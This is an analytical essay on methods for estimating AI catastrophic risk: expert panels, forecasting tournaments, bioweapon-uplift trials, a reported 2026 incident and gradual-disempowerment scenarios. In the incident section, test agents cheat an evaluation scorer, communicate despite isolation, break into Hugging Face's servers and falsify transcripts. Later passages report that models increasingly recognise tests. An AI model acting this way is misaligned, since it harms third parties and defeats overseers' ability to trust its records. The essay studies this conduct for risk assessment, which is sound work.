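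Wording can change the answers too. In the same survey, the researchers' median date was 2042 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for the automation of every occupation. A machine that can do every task could presumably do every job, so the 56-year gap probably comes largely from how the researchers understood the questions. An official who plans around 2042 without knowing about 2098 would be relying on one wording of the question.

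### Problems with the severity scale

A severity scale that covers ten kinds of harm has to treat very different things as equally bad. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, equates 100,000 deaths with $220 billion in damage, or $2.2 million per death. At that rate, the $100 billion threshold in the Delphi study corresponds to about 45,000 deaths, but the study places a million deaths at the same level. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their anchors may not be equivalent. An expert who thought mainly about money could therefore have called an outcome catastrophic when an expert who thought about deaths would not.

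The money threshold is also easier to reach than it looks. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. Five years at that rate would total about $105 billion, even if AI added nothing. One of the Delphi experts asked whether to rate total harm or only the added harm compared with a world without AI. This added harm, or marginal risk, is usually the more useful measure for decisions about AI rules. If some experts rated total harm instead, their ratings are too high for that purpose.

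The 24 categories also overlap. A terrorist who used AI to design a pathogen could count under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities", so adding up the percentages would count some disasters twice. It is also wrong to conclude that at least one catastrophe is nearly certain. Suppose 18 risks each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. But if the same conditions would trigger all of them or none, the chance is only 10%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for this joint probability, and they warn readers not to infer it.

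The ranking is also less precise than it looks. The five highest mean severities lay between 3.44 and 3.49, so their order means very little. All 272 experts also picked up to three risks that concerned them most, including risks outside their own fields. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use came eighth on this list but only twentieth by severity. Experts may have been reacting to headlines about risks outside their fields, or they may have cared about harms that the rubric captured poorly. Even the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, was a top concern for only 27% of the experts, compared with the 12.5% we would expect if everyone had picked three risks at random. Officials should therefore hesitate to describe the list as shared priorities.

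### Why a forecasting tournament gave much lower numbers

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament produced far lower estimates. Between June and October 2022, 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) predicted the risks from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. The organisers rewarded participants for accuracy and for giving reasons that helped others become more accurate. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did little to change either group's views.

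Saeri and colleagues report that the tournament's estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, with superforecasters at the low end and experts at the high end. The Delphi panel's estimate of 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is about 60 times the higher figure and about 2,000 times the lower one.

The definitions explain a lot of this. Karger says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that an event counted as a catastrophe in the tournament only if it killed at least 10% of the world's population within five years. That is about 800 million people, or 800 times the Delphi threshold for deaths.

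The size of the reduction in probability should depend on how quickly disasters become rarer as they get larger. Suppose the chance of a disaster halves each time the death toll quadruples, which is roughly the pattern for past wars. Raising the threshold 800-fold then divides the probability by the square root of 800, or about 28, which reduces 21.5% to 0.8%. If the Delphi experts were instead thinking of the $100 billion threshold, equivalent to about 45,000 deaths at the institute's rate, the tournament's threshold was nearly 18,000 times higher. The same rule would then reduce 21.5% to 0.16%.

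The tournament experts' 0.35% lies between these two results, so on this assumption the stricter definition could explain most or all of the gap between the two groups of experts, but not the superforecasters' 0.01%. The assumption could also be wrong for AI. If the main danger is a system that tries to take control of everything, a disaster that kills a million people might quite often go on to kill far more, and the probability would fall more slowly as the death toll rises than it does for wars.

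The two studies also combined answers differently, with Saeri and colleagues averaging the experts' probabilities and the tournament reporting medians. A few very worried people can raise an average a lot while barely moving a median. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the average estimate of extinction or a similar loss of power was 16.2%, over three times the median. But the difference in scope would tend to make the tournament's figure higher, since it covers AI as a whole, while the 21.5% covers just one of 24 categories.

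### How the tournament's forecasts have scored

We can't yet check the forecasts of catastrophe, but 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares what happened on four AI questions with the probabilities that each group had given to those outcomes in 2022:

| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
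|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. They didn't underestimate progress in every technology. Participants were too optimistic about green hydrogen, which cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the experts' median forecast had been $3.50. The results weaken one argument for preferring the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk, that their general forecasting record should carry over to AI. But AI improving faster than they expected doesn't by itself show that it is more dangerous than they expected.

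Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individuals did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The whole group's median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's, which is a good reason to ask many people.

Participants' accuracy on the short-run questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risks. The most accurate participants were not consistently more or less worried than the rest, so these scores do little to show who is right about extinction.

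### Weighting experts by their record

A panel's organisers don't have to weight every expert equally. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to people who do well on questions with known answers. The analyst mixes these "seed questions" in with the real ones. For email fraud, a seed question might be how many cases a certain bank recorded last quarter, which the analyst knows but the experts don't.

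For each question, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range that they are 90% sure contains the answer. With 20 seed questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one answer below the range, nine in the part of the range below the middle estimate, nine in the part above it, and one above the range. The accuracy score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, fit this pattern as badly or worse. An information score rewards narrow ranges, because a range such as "between zero and a trillion pounds" is likely to contain the answer but too wide to be useful. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get a weight, and typically gives no weight to anyone whose accuracy score is below a cut-off.

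In this invented example, three experts estimate the chance that AI-assisted fraud will cost more than £10 billion next year. The second column shows how many of the 20 seed answers fell below each expert's range, in its lower part, in its upper part and above it. I made up the information scores, but the accuracy scores follow from the counts.

| Expert | Seed answers | Accuracy | Information | Weight | Chance of over £10 billion |
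|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1, 8, 10, 1 | 0.97 | 1.0 | 71% | 2% |
| Ben | 2, 8, 7, 3 | 0.27 | 1.5 | 29% | 5% |
| Chris | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 | 2.0 | 0% | 20% |

A simple average of the three estimates is 9%. The weighted estimate is 0.71 × 2% + 0.29 × 5%, or 2.9%. Chris gave the narrowest ranges, but half of the correct answers fell outside them, so his estimate barely affects the weighted one.

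Performance weighting works best when the seed questions resemble the real one. Someone who can estimate last quarter's fraud can probably say something useful about next year's. There are no past AI takeovers to use as seed questions about extinction, and the tournament results suggest that skill on short-run questions is a poor substitute. The weights in the tournament would also have depended on which questions were used, since the AI questions alone would have favoured the experts, while all 38 would have given the two groups about the same weight. Performance weighting is therefore more promising for the individual links in a threat model than for the probability of the whole catastrophe.

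### Sceptics and concerned experts work together

After the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why the two sides disagreed so strongly about AI. It used an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify what would change their minds. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned domain experts spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 reading background material, making forecasts and debating online and on video calls. The concerned experts were referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by the effective altruism community, so they didn't represent AI experts in general.

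At the start, the median concerned participant gave a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers) by 2100. By the end, their median had fallen to 20%. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many of the participants who changed their estimates didn't attribute the change to the other side's arguments.

The participants then looked for "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most. One of the strongest was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But the institute calculated that learning the answer to one of the best cruxes would close only about 5% of the gap on average, or roughly one percentage point. The events that either side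 expected to see this decade would probably not resolve the rest of the disagreement.

The sceptical and concerned groups both thought powerful AI was about 90% likely to arrive by 2100, but they disagreed about how soon it would far surpass people in every relevant field, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from cases in which a more intelligent species had driven others to extinction. More data about current models won't easily settle which starting point is better.

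The groups' forecasts were much closer when the institute asked about a longer period and a wider set of bad outcomes, including a large fall in population or very low well-being. The concerned group's median probability for the next thousand years was 40%, and the sceptics' was 30%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) also stresses that some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe on that timescale.

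With only 22 participants, these medians could easily have come out differently. But the disagreement about how society would respond matters for anyone using the numbers. A sceptic may give a low probability partly because they expect governments to intervene in time. A minister who cites that low probability as a reason to do nothing undermines an assumption behind it. It would help if organisers asked for two estimates, one with a government response and one without, as Saeri and colleagues did in a rough way.

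### What the newer panels say

Since 2025 the institute has repeatedly surveyed the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a fixed group of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026, the median expert gave AI a 0.3% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. These questions used the tournament's strict definition of a catastrophe, the death of over 10% of humanity within five years.

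The estimates depended heavily on how quickly AI improves. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and at 10% if by 2030 it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves less time for laws and institutions to adapt, but some expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to act before so many people died.

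The panel also considered a much milder event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. Experts gave this a 62% chance by 2050, superforecasters 70% and the public 35%. The superforecasters' estimate was slightly higher than the experts', which suggests that superforecasters are sceptical mainly about extreme outcomes.

This gives another way to check the Delphi figures. The experts gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens by 2050, will happen by 2031. Multiplying 62% by 25% gives about 16%, although multiplying medians is only approximate. The Delphi panel gave several individual risks a higher chance than that of causing a million deaths or $100 billion in losses by late 2030. It is hard to see how a far worse outcome from one risk could be more likely than a milder one from any AI cause. The Delphi experts were probably more worried to begin with,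 or many of them were adding up years of diffuse losses instead of imagining a single event.

Panel members change their minds as AI improves. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), participants rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which credit cards rank at 7 and electricity at 8. Over nine months the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between them. The panel may still be underestimating AI progress. In spring 2026 its members predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person three to four hours. METR measured a model at just over three hours before the survey closed.

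The way a panel's numbers are reported can also introduce errors. When the Forecasting Research Institute launched its LEAP panel, it asked members to predict what share of them would later choose a slow, moderate or rapid scenario as the best description of AI progress by 2030. Its first report treated these shares as the probabilities of the scenarios. But a person who is 70% sure that progress will be slow may expect nearly everyone to agree once it has happened. After readers pointed this out, the institute corrected the report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

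AI models have recently become a source of forecasts too. The institute reports that one matched the accuracy of superforecasters on its benchmark in July 2026, and it now publishes the median forecast of four leading models. In September, the median chance of an AI catastrophe was 0.47% by 2030 and 6% by 2050, three times the human experts' figure for 2050. Individual models ranged from 1.5% to 7.5% for 2050, so the choice of model matters a lot. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which asked 241 models the extinction question from the AI researcher surveys, warns that their answers probably echo published expert polls in their training data. If so, agreement between the models and the experts would partly reflect the same opinions counted twice.

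## Testing a suspected risk with experiments and incident records

Expert estimates can show which links in a threat model deserve worry, but someone still has to test them. For example, one suspected risk is that a chatbot could help an amateur make a biological weapon. In an early classroom exercise, people without scientific training got chatbots to give them information an attacker might use. But no second group did the same assignment with only a search engine, so the exercise couldn't show whether the chatbots had added anything.

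To turn such a claim into a measurement, researchers need to:

1. Fix the threat model, including what counts as success.
2. Choose a baseline, usually similar people with a search engine and no AI.
3. Assign participants at random and measure the difference between the groups, with its uncertainty.
4. Ask what the test left out.
5. Repeat it as models improve.

Trials also need to define "amateur." *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, an Amazon study by Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), required biology participants to have passed at least one college course in a relevant life science but not completed a degree in one. The attacks they planned had to aim at 100 or more casualties. A trial with complete beginners, or with people who hold doctorates, would measure something different, and officials shouldn't treat any of these trials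 as a test of "AI and bioweapons" in general.

### Uplift and marginal risk

The simplest way to measure uplift, the help that AI gives people with a harmful task, is to subtract one success rate from another:

uplift = success rate with AI − success rate without AI

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), for example, reports the largest laboratory trial so far. The trial gave some novices the internet and others the internet plus AI. One task was to keep a batch of cells alive and growing, which is routine in many laboratories. Of the 77 people with AI, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the 76 without it, an uplift of 13.5 percentage points.

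Chance could have produced some of that gap. The standard error of the difference is √(0.688 × 0.312 ÷ 77 + 0.553 × 0.447 ÷ 76), or about 0.078. A 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors either way, from −2 to 29 percentage points, so the result is consistent with anything from no benefit to a large benefit from AI.

Marginal risk is the expected harm with the technology minus the expected harm without it. It depends not only on uplift on individual tasks but also on the rest of the threat model, including how many people try and how much damage a successful attempt does. Abi Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, points out that an attack with seven steps, each with a 50% chance of working, succeeds less than 1% of the time. If AI raised the chance for two of those steps to 90%, the attack would succeed about 2.5% of the time, which is still unlikely.

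The same arithmetic can also support the opposite worry. If AI raises the chance of success at each of the seven steps from 50% to 71%, the overall chance rises from 0.8% to about 9%. No single step would look dramatically easier in a trial, but the attack would be more than ten times as likely to work. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether AI helps only with planning or also with the hands-on steps.

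Measured uplift also depends on the baseline. Most trials compare AI plus the internet with the internet alone. In its 2026 system card (a developer's safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic measures uplift against what people could do with the tools of 2023, when AI was much weaker. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam with Kimi K3, an existing model, to find out what releasing Beam would add. This is a sensible way to measure the marginal risk of one release, but if every developer compares its model only with the previous one, each release can look harmless while the total help available to an attacker keeps growing.

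### The first trials and the safeguards of 2025

In one of the first controlled trials, published in 2024, the think tank RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with either the internet alone or the internet and an AI model. Gupta and colleagues report that the two sets of plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64). If AI made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large 64% of the time. The models dated from the summer of 2023, and a trial with 15 teams could have detected only a very large effect.

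OpenAI ran a bigger trial, also published in 2024, with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Some used only the internet, while others also had a research version of GPT-4 with fewer restrictions. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and the students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. Both trials tested written plans and involved no laboratory work.

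By 2025 the models were much better at biology, and Anthropic ran a trial before releasing Claude Opus 4. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes groups of eight to ten people who had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The institute compared seven developers that July and credited only Anthropic with a human uplift trial.

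Anthropic concluded from this and other tests that it could not rule out a dangerous degree of uplift. For that reason, it released Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, according to a summary of its *System card* (2025). Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that OpenAI and Google also increased their precautions that year. None of the companies had shown that a novice could build a weapon with its model. They acted because they could no longer rule this out, which is a much lower bar than statistical proof of harm.

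### What the trials of 2026 found

In February 2026, two research teams published results that seem to contradict each other. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Ten participants came from fields such as English and philosophy and alternated between working with AI and without it. Another 47 had scientific and programming backgrounds, and each worked either with AI or without it. Participants had up to 13 hours for the hardest problems.

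Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They outscored experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. The AI models often did better alone than with a novice, which suggests that the novices weren't using them as well as they could. A critique, *Novice Uplift?*, objects to the headline figure because accuracy rose only from about 5% to 17%. The ratio and the percentages are both correct, since AI had a large relative effect but most answers were still wrong.

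In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked in a real laboratory on five tasks that resemble parts of producing a virus. They worked alone, four hours a day, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

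Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. After the trial, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

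For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict this result. Hong and colleagues report that the combined forecast was for 12% of novices to finish the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. The forecasters overestimated both how many novices would finish and how much AI would help them, so a government that relied on their estimates alone would have expected far more uplift than the trial found.

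Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates but no weapons background to write a detailed plan for a difficult virology procedure in 16 hours. Six had only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had Claude Mythos Preview with its safeguards removed. Graders checked the plans for 18 errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Plans written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of these errors, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6, and were significantly better than those of the internet-only group. But Anthropic had defined a notable result as fewer than 1.8 errors, and nobody produced a complete plan.

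Results from such small trials are noisy. In the same report, people using the older Opus 4.5 had, oddly, averaged 5.6 errors, fewer than people using its successor. The Opus 4.5 users could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three, which may have helped, but averages for groups of ten also vary a good deal by chance.

The Amazon study covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. One group of non-experts planned without AI and then revised their plans with it, a second never used AI, and a third had AI from the start. This design let Gupta and colleagues measure separately how much AI helped people write a plan and how much it helped them improve one. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. The instructions in AI-assisted plans sometimes matched what an expert teacher would provide, but the study confirmed a material improvement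 only for radiological attacks. An official who saw only one overall score for "weapons of mass destruction" would miss that difference.

### What a null result leaves open

A trial that finds no significant uplift does not prove that AI is safe. Hong and colleagues designed their laboratory trial on the assumption that 18.8% of novices would complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4% with it. Far fewer succeeded in either group, which left few successes to compare. They calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. For the core tasks, the interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with either a large fall or a large rise in success. The results are still useful because they make it unlikely that those models had the very large effects on those novices that some people had feared.

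Reflection drew a stronger conclusion from weaker evidence. Its trial, reported in November 2026, asked novices to plan work on one pathogen with either Beam or Kimi K3, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. The sample was small, and one participant's result was an outlier. Reflection concluded that neither model offers material uplift to novices. But a trial this small and noisy could miss real uplift, and comparing two AI models can't show how much either helps beyond what a search engine offers.

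Researchers also disagree about why the laboratory novices did so badly. One explanation is that they lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing, such as recognising when cells look unhealthy. Olvera thinks the need for such skills, equipment and materials will prevent most people from making bioweapons. On this view, better chatbots would help only a little.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the AI models and found that the models had often given wrong advice. More recent models gave more accurate advice, so if bad advice caused many of the failures, a repeat of the trial could turn out quite differently. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, add that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience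 is a poor safeguard. SecureBio, which published both pieces, specialises in biosecurity and may be inclined to see danger there, but anyone who doubts the claim about advice can test it by repeating the trial with current models.

Repeating the laboratory trial would take time. It ended in August 2025, and by the time its results appeared the following February, the models it used were out of date. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends running a trial roughly every six months, separate from developers' hectic release schedules, and says the main obstacle is a lack of skilled staff, more than a lack of money. Rechecking old conversations against new models is quicker, but it can't show whether people would carry out the new models' better advice correctly.

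Trials also differ from real attacks in ways that can make the result too high or too low. Participants in the laboratory trial had all the equipment they needed and didn't have to obtain materials in secret, so their success rate may be too high. But they had no help from colleagues, could work only during the sessions, and got just four hours of training in how to use AI, so a determined attacker might do better. GovAI says nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real effect.

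Testing novices also leaves a gap in the evidence about experts. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that uplift for experts matters more and will come first. Experts can notice a wrong answer and ask a better question, and they start much closer to success. The 2024 OpenAI trial weakly supports this view, since the biologists gained more than the students. But trained biologists with bad intentions are much rarer than untrained people with bad intentions, so which group adds more to the marginal risk depends on how many people in each would try.

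A developer can take precautions without waiting for a trial to confirm a risk. Under its current policy, Anthropic already treats several Claude models as able to give people with basic technical training significant help with known weapons. It also limits access to Claude Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations because of the model's skill in biology and cybersecurity.

### Loss of control, from argument to laboratory

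Researchers have tested the risk of biological misuse in trials, but they have no case of the harm itself to study. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* notes that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project on its own. For loss of control, nobody can safely run a trial of the full scenario, but there is now a serious incident to examine.

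The argument that AI agents will seek power whatever their goals came before experiments to test it. Researchers can test it by looking for specific behaviours. An agent might use forbidden methods, escape containment, work with other agents without permission, hide its actions, or resist being stopped.

They had seen some of this in tests before July 2026. Bengio and colleagues reported in February that models were exploiting loopholes in evaluations more often. A sceptic could fairly reply that cheating on a test harms nobody, and that researchers may have set up situations in which a model would misbehave. Laboratory results like these show that a behaviour is possible, but not whether it would occur without an experimenter arranging it.

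### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible, and many of the agents assigned them began looking for ways to cheat. Roughly 1,200 agents found a way to message one another, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and got into its servers.

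OpenAI invited two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the attack seemed mainly an attempt to learn how the automated scorer worked so that the agents could fool it. Stealing the answers was less important, since many agents had already concluded that their tasks were impossible.

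The investigators' findings cover several of the behaviours in the loss-of-control argument:

| Behaviour | What METR found | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Using forbidden methods | Over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board quickly joined the attack, and agents' written reasoning recognised that it was out of bounds | How often agents with solvable tasks would do this |
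| Breaking containment | Agents communicated despite the intended isolation and entered another company's servers | How they would fare against stronger barriers |
| Working together | Agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and divided up the work | How much the cooperation helped, since they never found a general way to fool the scorer |
| Hiding their actions | About 7% of the transcripts examined contained falsified records, all on a small scale | Whether the investigators missed better-hidden cases |

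The incident shows that AI agents can do these things outside a staged demonstration and harm a third party. OpenAI set up the test, but nobody asked the agents to attack Hugging Face.

The incident only partly supports the wider argument about AI seeking power. The agents gained access to other systems as a means to an end, which largely fits the argument. But their goal was a good score on a test, and some risked their own chances in experiments to gather information for the others. Several crashed their own runs this way. That fits poorly with a simple picture in which every agent protects itself first, although agents that make sacrifices for one another could be harder to control as a group than selfish ones.

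The incident also does not show that people had permanently lost control. Activity fell sharply when many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and Hugging Face cut off the agents' access the next day. However, agents continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after that, and METR's investigation did not cover those events. It also did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how their training had produced this behaviour.

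We also can't use these figures to estimate how common such behaviour is. Of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched, only about 1,200 joined the message board, but others might have joined if they had found it. The agents that joined influenced one another, so the 700 attackers can't be counted as independent cases. Researchers could learn more from an experiment that gave some agents solvable tasks and others impossible ones, and varied whether they could communicate. As in an uplift trial, they would compare groups that differed in one condition.

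*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written by one of the investigators for Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last one. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about model behaviour in cybersecurity tests. That is a fairly modest change for such a striking event, but it seems reasonable because the record shows what agents can do and very little about how often they would do it.

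### Models that recognise tests, and developers that run them

Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, a good test result is weak evidence of how it will behave with customers. Uplift trials are less affected because participants do much of the task themselves, but a trial would still underestimate the uplift if the model gave worse advice than it could.

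The ExploitGym agents expected an AI grader to read their transcripts for signs of cheating, so they worked on ways to falsify them, although OpenAI's version of the test had no such grader. In the cases METR examined, the agents' reasoning about falsification concerned only the automated scorer, never deceiving people. But people also use these transcripts to check what an agent has done, so falsified records could mislead an investigator whatever the agent intended.

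Tests also depend on who runs them. A developer that tests its own product usually chooses the participants, the model version, when to stop and how much to publish. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's tests on Claude Mythos 5.1, found that the tests relied heavily on the judgement of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons. Anthropic disclosed no third-party check of this part of its assessment. The reviewers still agreed with its conclusion that the model was unlikely to replace the rare expertise needed for a new kind of weapon.

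Studies vary in how independent they are of their sponsors. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure in advance, and an independent statistician assigned people to the groups. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the trial's advisory board, but it had no authority over the design. A sponsor has much less room to influence the result under this arrangement than in an unpublished company test.

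OpenAI kept more control over the Hugging Face investigation. It set the dates, agreed to seven questions and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators spent six days on its premises and could not run experiments on the main model involved. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. To help read some 1,300 very long transcripts, they relied on AI agents that were often unreliable. They say OpenAI was forthcoming and that, except where their report notes otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

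A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, objects that OpenAI took credit for an independent investigation while imposing very restrictive terms. The reader calls for the kind of access that American transport accident investigators have. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR itself wants fuller inquiries that last weeks or months, trace misbehaviour back to training, and check whether the planned fixes would work.

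METR also says that, while drafting its report, it considered that harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. It says this concern affected some decisions about wording and redaction, though it stands by its findings. More time would not remove this pressure, but investigators with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

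## Checking gradual scenarios against how institutions change

For some suspected risks, researchers can't run a trial or investigate an incident. One such risk is that AI could take away people's influence over their own societies so slowly that nobody stops it. The harm would take decades and affect whole countries, and researchers would have no world without AI for comparison. But this scenario depends on a premise about how institutions behave, which political scientists, sociologists and historians know quite a lot about. They can check that premise even though nobody can test the whole scenario.

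### Two scenarios of slow decline

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) starts from the observation that these systems serve people fairly well today, though nothing guarantees that they will. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems can't run without human labour and thought.

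In the United States, payments to workers have made up around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Companies therefore have to please customers who mostly earned their money by working. Governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, so even a dictator can't ignore the population entirely. If AI does the work, companies and governments will need people less, and people will have less influence over them. This can happen without any AI system rebelling, because firms that keep humans in charge of decisions lose business to firms that don't, and governments fear falling behind other governments.

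Kulveit and colleagues expect losses in one system to spread to the others. A company that saves money by replacing its staff can spend some of the savings lobbying for rules that make further replacement easier. Attempts to fix the problem can also move it elsewhere. If a state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can still buy food, but they depend on a government that no longer relies on their taxes. In the milder version, people live comfortably but decide very little. In the harsher one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they struggle to meet basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues describe ways to slow the process but admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping it.

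*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a slow build-up that ends in collapse. In its thought experiment, set in 2040, deepfakes have made public debate nearly impossible, criminals hack smart mirrors and refrigerators to steal people's identities, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A society could perhaps survive each of these harms alone. Then a cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments that are too divided to cooperate drift into war.

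Civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, so anyone proposing a gradual AI scenario has to explain why the collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh argues that today's societies are far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted trade and daily life around the world. That makes a worldwide crisis plausible, but most economies recovered from the pandemic, so the example doesn't show that the damage would last.

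Both scenarios share the premise that institutions could change step by step and that efforts to oppose the changes would fail. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protests and strikes, and Kasirzadeh expects citizens to resist surveillance and governments to respond by watching them more closely.

### Four forms of slow change

In *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (2010), a standard work of political science, Mahoney and Thelen distinguish four ways an institution can change without a coup or revolution.

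Layering means adding new rules to old ones. Social democrats across Europe stopped conservatives from dismantling public pensions but couldn't stop them from adding voluntary private pensions. The conservatives hoped the private schemes would gradually become more important.

Drift means leaving rules unchanged while circumstances alter their effect. As Japanese voters moved to the cities, the ruling Liberal Democratic Party neglected to move parliamentary seats with them. The countryside ended up with more than its share of seats, which helped the party stay in power.

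Conversion means putting old rules to new uses. The American constitution lets Congress regulate commerce "among the several states", and politicians and judges used that clause to justify labour rights in the 1930s and civil rights laws in the 1960s.

Displacement means replacing the old rules. It can be sudden, as in a revolution, or slow, as in China, where market institutions grew up beside state-controlled ones and gradually drew people away from them.

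Which form occurs depends on how easily defenders of the existing rules can veto a change and how much discretion people have when they interpret or enforce the rules. American workplace safety, for example, has varied greatly between presidents under the same laws, because some administrations enforced them vigorously and others didn't.

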